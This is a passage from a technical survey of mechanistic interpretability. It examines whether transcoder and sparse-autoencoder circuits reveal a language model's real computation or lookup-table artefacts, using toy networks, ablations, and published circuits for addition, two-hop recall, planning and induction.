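As an illustration, suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the product p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes the correct output with one active feature, where the faithful solution needs three. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the original function lowers only its first output to 0.9. The datapoint feature's activation also falls to 0.9, but this lowers all three outputs. If no other feature is active, the replacement is therefore wrong on this nearby input, even though it is correct on p. When p made up 5 per cent of Olah's data, the ordinary features for the three numbers had in fact rotated so that they no longer fired on p.

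A datapoint feature of this kind forms only if the transcoder's training data repeats the point p and the training penalises active features. Without the penalty, handling p with one feature instead of three has no advantage. Olah varied both the repetition and the penalty, and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed.

To detect them, he compared what a feature writes along p as a whole with what it writes to any one of p's three numbers. If c is the feature's contribution to the output on p, and p̂ is p scaled to length 1, the feature's memorisation score is

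max(0, c·p̂ − the largest of c_1, c_2 and c_3).

A datapoint feature that writes (1, 1, 1) has c·p̂ = √3 ≈ 1.73 and scores 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) has c·p̂ ≈ 0.58, which is less than 1, so it scores 0. Olah calls the measure crude, and it can't be applied directly to a language model because it requires knowing the repeated point and the faithful features in advance.

His proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. At p, the original function's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal for the first three numbers and zeros off it, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature above gives a one in all nine places. Jacobian matching adds the penalty

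‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

to the training, where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Computing both tables in full would be too expensive for a real layer, so Olah multiplies each by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy example this removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

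A transcoder can artificially lower this penalty by using features with large weights and strongly negative constant terms. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they contribute a lot to the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features makes this harder. A perfect Jacobian match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other uses. A transcoder should ignore the small ones. He describes the whole note as very preliminary and low-confidence.

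### From repeated points to frequent phrases

Frequent n-grams may act like p when researchers train dictionaries on text, though this is an inference from the toy example, which contained no text. Dictionary training rewards sparsity, and Dooms and Wilhelm's counts showed that a few n-grams are vastly more common than the rest, so both conditions hold. A transcoder could use fewer active features by learning a single feature for "in order to", even if the model's MLP layer handles the phrase with several general features. A circuit drawn with that transcoder would contain a lookup-table entry that the model doesn't have.

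The parallel is imperfect because p is the same vector every time, whereas the activation at the end of "in order to" varies with the earlier text. The closest real case is the first MLP layer in the Pythia models, where every common token is a repeated point because the layer receives the same input each time the token occurs. A table of tokens in that layer couldn't mislead anyone about the input claim, but it could mislead them about the mechanism, for instance by giving "walking" and "talking" separate features where the model has a shared response to "-ing".

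Shabalin and Piotrowski provide some indirect evidence. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single MLP neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's corresponding vectors. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means they are the same up to a constant factor. The neuron-like features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

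Neurons almost never had the right two-token phrase in the text that activated them most strongly, so the transcoder features that detect phrases are probably in the group that least resembles the MLP layer's local behaviour. That would be a reason to doubt these features, but it wouldn't show that they are artefacts of the transcoder, because the model could also represent a phrase weakly across many neurons. Some models do have neurons for phrases. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model (one with many alternative MLP blocks, of which only a few run for each token), the neurons matched the phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases.

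Transcoders don't seem to be worse than SAEs in general. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two in a testbed where the true features are known. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's.

A researcher who suspects that a phrase feature is an artifact of dictionary training can retrain the transcoder from a different random start and check whether the feature reappears. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for dictionaries of several sizes and counted the features that had a close match in the other run. They found matches for about 9,800 of roughly 32,000 features in one dictionary, but only about 22,000 of a million in another. A phrase feature that disappears in the second run is weak evidence that the model stores the phrase. One that reappears may still be an artifact, because both transcoders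 train on the same text and could memorise the same common phrases.

### When a transcoder skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders allow another shortcut, because each feature can write to all later layers as well as its own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates it in a network whose correct circuit is known. The researchers set the weights by hand so that two MLP layers compute

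(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = max(0, a − b − 1)
f = max(0, b − a − 1)
g = max(0, c − d − 1)
h = max(0, d − c − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1, and in the reverse case f is 1. So e + f is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer's single neuron, i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1), is therefore 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

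The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 32 features per layer, on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four each detect that one of the pairs matches. The eight features produce the first layer's output through one set of decoder vectors and the final answer through another. The researchers describe this as a lookup table, although it doesn't have one row per input. When the answer is false, two or three features are active and their contributions cancel.

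A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer's output, recovered the real second step. Its second-layer features read only from e, f, g and h.

An ablation can distinguish the two circuits. When a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to 0 before the second layer runs reduces i to 0. But in the cross-layer circuit, nothing depends on e, so the predicted value of i stays at 1.

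The sparsity penalty helps to explain the shortcut. For a feature with several decoder vectors, the usual penalty depends on the norm of the concatenated vectors. Four vectors of norm 1 have a concatenated norm of 2, but if they belonged to four separate features with the same activation, their norms would be penalized separately and sum to 4. Designs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize extra decoder vectors.

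Readers of an online version raised some good objections. One wanted to see inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, on which the replacement and the original give different outputs, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers found the test interesting but thought faithfulness required more than matching outputs, since two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Another reader thought a single layer could do the whole task and asked whether the missing step mattered. The researchers replied that the original has two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task.

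Calling the circuit a lookup would be wrong as a claim about the network's mechanism, because the transcoder has a stored table where the network computes the output in two steps. The missing step doesn't affect a claim about inputs, since both circuits make the output depend on all four inputs in the same way.

To see whether real models are affected, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer version had similar numbers of active features across layers.

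They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B built with existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, prompts written for the purpose and sentences from the internet. The researchers report using 60 prompts in one place and 45 in another. For each graph, they summed the positive edges from each layer into the top logit. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

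This is weaker evidence than the toy network provides. The two Gemma dictionaries came from different teams, so other differences in training may have contributed. A faithful cross-layer transcoder should also shift some weight to early layers. If a feature persists through ten layers, a cross-layer transcoder represents it once, in the layer where it first appears, while per-layer transcoders represent it again in each layer. The researchers acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut.

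A preliminary result from Shabalin and Piotrowski also supports this. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful to the original computation.

There is no tested fix yet. The researchers' preferred idea was to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that four vectors of length 1 would incur a total penalty of 4. A reader who had tried something like this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across the layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would stop a feature in the first layer from writing directly to the last.

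### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The choice of transcoder can determine whether a circuit looks like a lookup. In the MIT software licence, "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", and Gemma-2-2B predicts it with near certainty. The same researchers drew the circuit for this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

The per-layer graph contains two important groups of late features at the last token. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they favour "sell". On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and corrects the result with memorised text.

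The cross-layer graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that fires at the commas in this particular list. These connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. This graph looks like a lookup table from the licence's tokens to its next word.

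To show that the present-tense features are real, the researchers had a language model write 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features fired at the expected places in 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and none of the controls. When they pushed the features in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention had a similar effect on a licence they had made up.

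The features are evidently not specific to the MIT licence, but they activated in only 11 out of 20 cases, which is not reliable. The steering result is also ambiguous. The features' decoder vectors promote present-tense verbs, so subtracting them should favour other verb forms whether or not the model normally uses these features here. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer graph may be right and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder.

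Neither graph shows whether the prediction is an n-gram lookup in the input sense, meaning that it depends only on a short window of text. The phrase before "sell" is short and appears in very many software files. If "distribute, sublicense, and/or" is enough to produce "sell" regardless of the earlier text, the prediction is such a lookup, even if the per-layer graph is correct. Running the original model on the phrase without the earlier licence text would test this.

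### What fixed attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs can also make a contextual circuit look like a lookup, because they hold the attention patterns fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the edges therefore don't account for the features' effect on those patterns.

Suppose an attention head can add up to 5 to the logit of "mind" by attending to the last token, "in" (the numbers are invented). After "Please keep that in", it gives "in" an attention weight of 0.8 and adds 4. After "Please put that in", it attends mostly to the beginning-of-text marker, so "in" gets a weight of 0.1 and the head adds only 0.5. The graph for the first prompt would show an edge of 4 from "in" to "mind" and no edge from "keep". It would look like a bigram lookup because all the edge weight comes from the last token's position, although "keep" accounts for most of the edge's strength.

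*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where the missing part was the central step of the computation. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly answered "B", for 1945. The original graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer. That edge looks like plain copying and doesn't explain why the model copied "B" rather than "A" or "C".

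To find out, they broke down the attention scores. A head's score for attending from one position to another is a product of the two residual-stream vectors and the fixed matrix W_QK. If SAE features approximate both vectors, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ s_i r_j (u_i · W_QK v_j), summed over all pairs i and j.

Here s_i and u_i are the activation and decoder vector of a feature at the attending position, and r_j and v_j are those of a feature at the attended position. Each term for a pair of features shows how much that pair contributed to where the head attended. Further terms cover constants and reconstruction error.

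In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended more to positions where a "correct answer" feature was active, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature at option B and strengthened it at another option, the model's answer changed. The heads were using information about which answer was right, and the original graph could not represent that information.

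An even clearer case is a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether bananas are yellow and "No" when asked whether they are red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from features at "banana", and the small differences between those features didn't explain the different answers. The information was carried by different heads. One set attended strongly to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another when it didn't. A graph that omits the heads shows only "banana" leading to "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other. Kamath and colleagues flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No" by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one only in the input these heads read from the attending position.

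Kamath and colleagues' method also has to identify which heads carried each edge. With transcoders, an edge can pass through heads in many layers, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has 12 heads and information can also skip the layer, there are 13 options per layer and 371,293 routes through five layers. They avoided this growth by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may describe only the prompt at hand.

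The method explains attention scores but not the attention pattern. Softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because all the others scored badly, and the researcher has to check for this by hand. Error terms also hid part of the multiple-choice circuit, including much of how the "correct answer" features arose. In the "Aunt Sally" example, where the model repeats a name from earlier in the text, the researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of heads, probably because later heads compensate for earlier ones.

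Other methods address the same problem. Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes multitoken transcoders, which replace an attention layer with features that each have their own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried these, but the reconstruction errors built up over the layers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which a head compares two positions into a few readable components and uses them to explain why the head attends to a particular token.

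*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse. On ten attribution graphs, explaining 90 per cent of the attention-related effects took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The circuits are much easier to read, but the extra training changes the model, so a lookup found in the sparse version might not exist in the original.

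### Token features in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what a dictionary finds when the model has not learned a table of tokens during training. The test matters because a dictionary full of token features might suggest that the model did learn one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of the same models. Some versions kept the trained embeddings and replaced all the other weights with noise, while others replaced the embeddings too.

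For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on the feature's strongest examples, then used that description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new examples. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped for the larger models and were further apart for the smallest.

The exception was a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. Its features scored close to chance. So the features of the randomised models seem to be readable because each token always has the same embedding, and random layers preserve enough of that embedding for an SAE to recover it.

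One feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on "trainers", in both the sports-shoe and the coaching sense, and another on "papers". To measure how much features depended on single tokens, Heap and colleagues added up each feature's activation on each token in its strongest examples and computed the entropy of the shares. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the activation and about 2.1 if eight tokens share it equally. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, as features came to depend less on single tokens. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

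The presence of token features shows very little about whether a model uses a lookup. An untrained model's dictionary contains many token features, even though the model has no useful next-token table. These features reflect the token identity present in the activations, but they are evidence of a lookup only if they also promote the usual next tokens. Features that respond consistently to a meaning across many tokens are better evidence of learning, because Heap and colleagues found them only in the trained models.

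Their entropy measure relies on the strongest examples, which is a common weakness, and it doesn't show what share of a dictionary's features are token features. A researcher who finds that 40 per cent of a circuit's features are token features would want the same figure for a randomised copy of the model. If it were also 40 per cent, the count would not be evidence of anything the model had learned.

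### Dictionaries with random parts

A different control randomises the dictionary and leaves the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions that features write never changed. In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that activate features never changed, and only the thresholds and decoders could learn. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder vector could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8.

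The table gives their results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a person's profession. Editing measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a subject without affecting other facts about that subject.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
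| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the baselines match the trained SAEs. The interpretability scores are similar, 0.87 against 0.90, but the headline figures of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder that does well at probing is far behind at editing. Across the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The baselines still come close enough to give reason to distrust the benchmarks.

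The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, and the encoder is trained without constraints. The frozen encoder is a stricter test because the directions that activate its features are random. About 30 per cent of those features still had interpretability scores above 0.7.

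This suggests how a token feature might arise by chance. If the current token determines much of an activation, some tokens' activations will lie further along any random direction than the rest. A feature in that direction with a high enough threshold would fire only on those tokens, and its top examples would look like a deliberately chosen set of words. Korznikov and colleagues didn't count token features, so this is a guess.

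Their experiment with artificial data shows how much a dictionary can leave out. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

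If the same holds for language models, a dictionary would find features for common tokens and phrases first and miss many rarer contextual ones. The effects of the missing features would end up in the error terms of an attribution graph, and the labelled nodes would make the computation look more like a lookup than it is. So a graph is poor evidence for a lookup when error terms supply much of the final logit, even if every labelled node is a token feature.

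Neither group ran these controls on transcoders, which most current circuits use. The equivalent test would be to train the same transcoder on a randomised copy of the model, apply the same criterion for token features to both dictionaries, and compare the share of token features in each layer.

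## Applying the tests to published circuits

The best-known feature circuits come from studies of other questions, such as how a model adds or whether it plans ahead, so these studies include only some of the tests for a lookup. Their examples are also favourable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they highlight the successes.

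### Addition

The lookup table features for "calc: 36+59=" belong to a larger circuit. Ameisen and colleagues found three parallel paths at the final "=". One computes the last digit of the answer, and the other two estimate its size at low and moderate precision. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. A low-precision feature puts the sum near 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

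The circuit needs some intermediate step of this kind. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, so for two digits x and y it has the form u(x) + v(y) + c. Then

[u(1) + v(4) + c] + [u(2) + v(3) + c] = [u(1) + v(3) + c] + [u(2) + v(4) + c].

If the feature fires on 1+4 and on 2+3, its input is above the threshold in both cases. Its inputs on 1+3 and 2+4 add up to the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, and the feature fires on a sum that isn't 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. The same argument applies to the model's own neurons, so the intermediate step probably isn't just an artifact of the dictionary, although the model may split the computation differently.

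Of the four cases, the addition circuit has the most thoroughly tested input claim. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's activation at "=" for all 10,000 addition prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99. A bigram lookup would give the same activation every time, but the activations varied with the two numbers, forming stripes and grids when plotted. The researchers had first used examples from ordinary text to label one feature as a feature for sums ending in 5, but the plots showed that it was a feature for 6 + 9.

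They then set groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9 and the original tens digit. If suppressing one digit makes the model add the other to itself, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results support separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, but not this explanation of how suppression changes the last digit.

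These tests rule out a bigram lookup but not a longer one. If each number is one token, the last four tokens contain the whole sum, so a 5-gram table with 10,000 rows could store every answer. The better evidence against such a table is that the features respond to pairs of digits and that one feature is used in many different texts.

Lindsey and colleagues found the 6 + 9 feature active in astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model must predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The text doesn't mention 1959, and a page number separates the volume from the year, so an n-gram table would need a row for every possible page number. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

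The circuit contains a stored table, but it is indexed by a pair of digits that the model has gathered or recalled, much as the greater-than circuit is indexed by an earlier year. Ameisen and colleagues also checked the weights. They included only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, because features that never fire together can have large but meaningless connections. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from the features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, as an addition table requires.

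But the table's entries do more than add fixed scores to the next-token logits. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answers 27.

The main missing test is an n-gram baseline. If a corpus contains the full sum, its counts probably favour the right answer, so the baseline would be informative only on sums that the corpus lacks. Testing subtraction would also help. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, describes models that treat operations as if the order of the numbers didn't matter. This error wouldn't show up in addition, because 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 have the same answer.

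### Two-hop recall

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. It could also have stored a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph by Lindsey and colleagues includes the intermediate step. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features that promote capitals to produce "Austin". To test this in the original model, they set each group of features to a negative value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features that promote capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals but hardly affected "Texas".

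The swap that changed the answer to "Sacramento" used "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

The Dallas and Oakland prompts both end in "is", so a bigram lookup couldn't answer both. A trigram lookup might distinguish them, since the city is the second-to-last token. But suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals, so the output also seems to depend on "capital", seven tokens from the end. A simple check would be to replace "capital" with "governor" and keep the last six tokens the same.

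The first step may itself be a lookup. "Texas" features probably fire on "Dallas" in most texts, so token-conditional mean ablation at that position would leave them almost unchanged. The same ablation would remove them at the final "is", where they are usually inactive. A model can therefore chain two simple associations to make a prediction that a lookup table for the last token alone could not make.

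Lindsey and colleagues say that the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning", meaning a direct route from Dallas to Austin. The swap doesn't measure how much this route contributes. If "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 5 logits, the "Texas" features might supply 3 of them and the direct route 2, or the other way round. In either case, a strong enough swap could put "Sacramento" ahead, because the researchers choose how strongly to activate "California". To measure the direct route, they could set the "Texas" features to zero without activating others in their place and see how much of the lead remains.

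Cross-layer transcoders make the direct route harder to judge because they can skip steps. An edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" may hide an intermediate step that the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph built with per-layer transcoders contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction and collapsed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps into features in layer 1. The "Texas" step is more credible because it appeared even though cross-layer transcoders tend to remove such steps.

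### Shortcuts in multi-hop questions

The direct route may come from co-occurrence. Texts about Dallas often mention Austin, so a model could learn to promote "Austin" whenever "Dallas" and "capital" are both in the prompt. The words can be any distance apart, so this is closer to a skip-trigram than to an n-gram lookup, and an n-gram baseline would miss it.

Before feature circuits were common, researchers looked for the two steps separately. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the unstated link, or bridge entity, is Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they tested whether the model's internal recall of Wonder was stronger when the prompt described him than when it described someone else. The second hop is using what the model knows about his mother.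 They treat evidence of both hops as a sign of two-step reasoning, but a model could recall Wonder and still get the answer from a direct association. A swap like the one from Texas to California helps show whether the answer depends on the bridge entity.

*Opening the Black Box* concludes that models frequently bypass the intermediate step. Part of its evidence comes from research on editing facts in models, where failures often come from "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last entities directly. Suppose an edit teaches a model that Dallas is in Oklahoma, but the model still names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin would explain why the edit didn't change the answer.

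Invented facts can rule out co-occurrence. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. A similar test for the Dallas circuit would teach the model that an invented town is in Texas, then ask for the capital of the town's state. No training text would mention the town together with Austin. A correct answer would show that the model can take both steps, though not that it does so for Dallas, where a shortcut is available.

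Success on new combinations of facts doesn't rule out a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) addresses a flaw in the usual artificial datasets, which don't teach a model that the bridge entity is the same thing when it is the answer to one question and when it is the subject of the next. Small transformers could answer unfamiliar two-hop questions once they were also trained to map each bridge entity to itself, but a one-layer model still did so with a shortcut. The study also reports signs of widespread shortcut-like memorisation in modern language models.

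A model trained on two-hop questions can also develop distinct stages. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers of such a model and found that, by layer 5, the bridge entity already had a high probability at the position of the first relation. This shows that the entity was present at an intermediate stage, but only an intervention could show that the second hop used it.

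The ability also varies widely between models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests a very simple two-hop question whose facts are all in the prompt, which gives three birth years and three statements linking people born in the same year. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and no model in the study reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. Without extra background text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers moved more than 5 percentage points from the guessing rate. Frontier models do much better. *Think Fast* (2026), which tests them without letting them write out their reasoning, found that the best could reliably track data over five or six hops.

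These results don't establish which route the model takes to a particular answer. Useful conflict prompts for the Dallas circuit would be ones where co-occurrence and geography favor different answers. Nashua is in New Hampshire, whose capital is Concord, but it is close to Boston, the capital of Massachusetts. If counts confirm that texts mention Nashua with Boston more often than with Concord, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Nashua is" would separate the two explanations.

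### Planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for saying that a model chose a word before writing it. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write a context that fits that word or concept. An "Austin" feature active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet the first condition, but it wouldn't meet the second because the model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

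In the main test, Qwen-3 models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The planned word is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". Every model was right on more than 80 per cent of the prompts where the next word should be "a", but accuracy on the "an" prompts depended on model size.

| Qwen-3 models | When the answer is "an" | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
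| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always predict "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Partly successful, improving with size | Far fewer active on failures than on successes |
| 14B | Right more than 80% of the time | Many active on both successes and failures |

A bigram baseline would favour "a" over "an" on every prompt, because every prompt ends in "is", and "is a" is much more common in English than "is an". Only the "an" prompts are therefore conflict prompts, which can distinguish planning from a lookup. The smallest models make exactly the choices this baseline would make.

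The interventions showed the same pattern. When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the models did worse on "an" prompts and hardly changed on "a" prompts. Where models had failed, multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved the "an" results, but multiplying random features didn't help. It seems that a general preference for "a" is enough for most sentences, and the planning features matter when the model has to overcome that preference.

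Zero ablation usually can't separate the effect of context from the effect of the last token, but here it nearly can. An "accountant" feature is probably inactive on almost every "is" in ordinary text, so its token-conditional mean at that position is close to zero. Setting it to zero therefore removes little except the contribution of context.

The "accountant" feature might also promote "an" directly, as an entry in a stored table would. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore run through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

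The "a/an" test doesn't rule out a longer lookup. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that had probably appeared in the models' training data, and a corpus may well contain "handles financial records is an accountant". An n-gram baseline with a window of five or six tokens might then predict "an". The study doesn't report n-gram counts for these phrases.

A second task is harder to explain as an n-gram lookup. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the next word should be "is", because one dog remains. The last two tokens can't determine the verb, and a lookup table that used more of the context would need rows for different pairs of numbers and different animals. Models smaller than 14B could work out the number but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

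Rhyming poetry tests planning over a longer distance. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" and "habit" features active on the line break before this line. Changing these features altered the probability of the final word, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. If each word is one token, the line break is seven tokens before the final word, so a lookup over the previous six tokens can't explain the result.

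The features also affected the words in between, as backward planning requires. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. But the researchers found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the dictionary may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned.

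*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found less planning of this kind in Qwen-3. The researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of 985 first lines. The 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for its normal rhymes, which is evidence of forward planning.

The test for backward planning removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lines hadn't prepared for it any better than the originals.

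In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word were active shortly before that word, as with "night" in "in the night". An n-gram table would also predict this word, since "night" often follows "in the". In these cases, the final word is weak evidence of planning. The earlier choice to begin the phrase is more informative, because the table doesn't explain why the model started that phrase.

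### Induction

Induction means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally".

In a two-layer transformer with only attention, one head can record at each position which token came before it. When "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, another head, called an induction head, attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", because the token before "Sally" was "Aunt". It then raises the logit for "Sally".

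The rule is as simple as a bigram table, but its counts come from the prompt:

P(b | a) = (times b followed a earlier in the prompt) / (earlier occurrences of a).

In the example, "Aunt" has occurred once before and "Sally" followed it, so the probability of "Sally" is 1. Real heads only approximate this rule, since softmax spreads their attention and other parts of the model also contribute. But changing the name in the first sentence would change the prediction even if the last token stayed the same, so induction isn't a lookup in the corpus's bigram table.

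The feature tests could easily suggest that the "Aunt Sally" circuit is only a lookup. A "Sally" feature may respond only to that name, regardless of context, and a feature that promotes "Sally" may do only that. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found direct edges between features of these two kinds. The graph doesn't show the central step, in which the attention head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Kamath and colleagues later examined this step through the attention scores.

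Two changes to the text would test the parts separately. Replacing "Sally" with "Martha" should change the prediction to "Martha", and a graph with frozen attention patterns could reproduce this because the head would still copy from the same position. Replacing the first "Aunt" with "Cousin" removes the match, so an induction head should attend less to "Sally", but in a graph with frozen attention patterns the head would keep copying the name.

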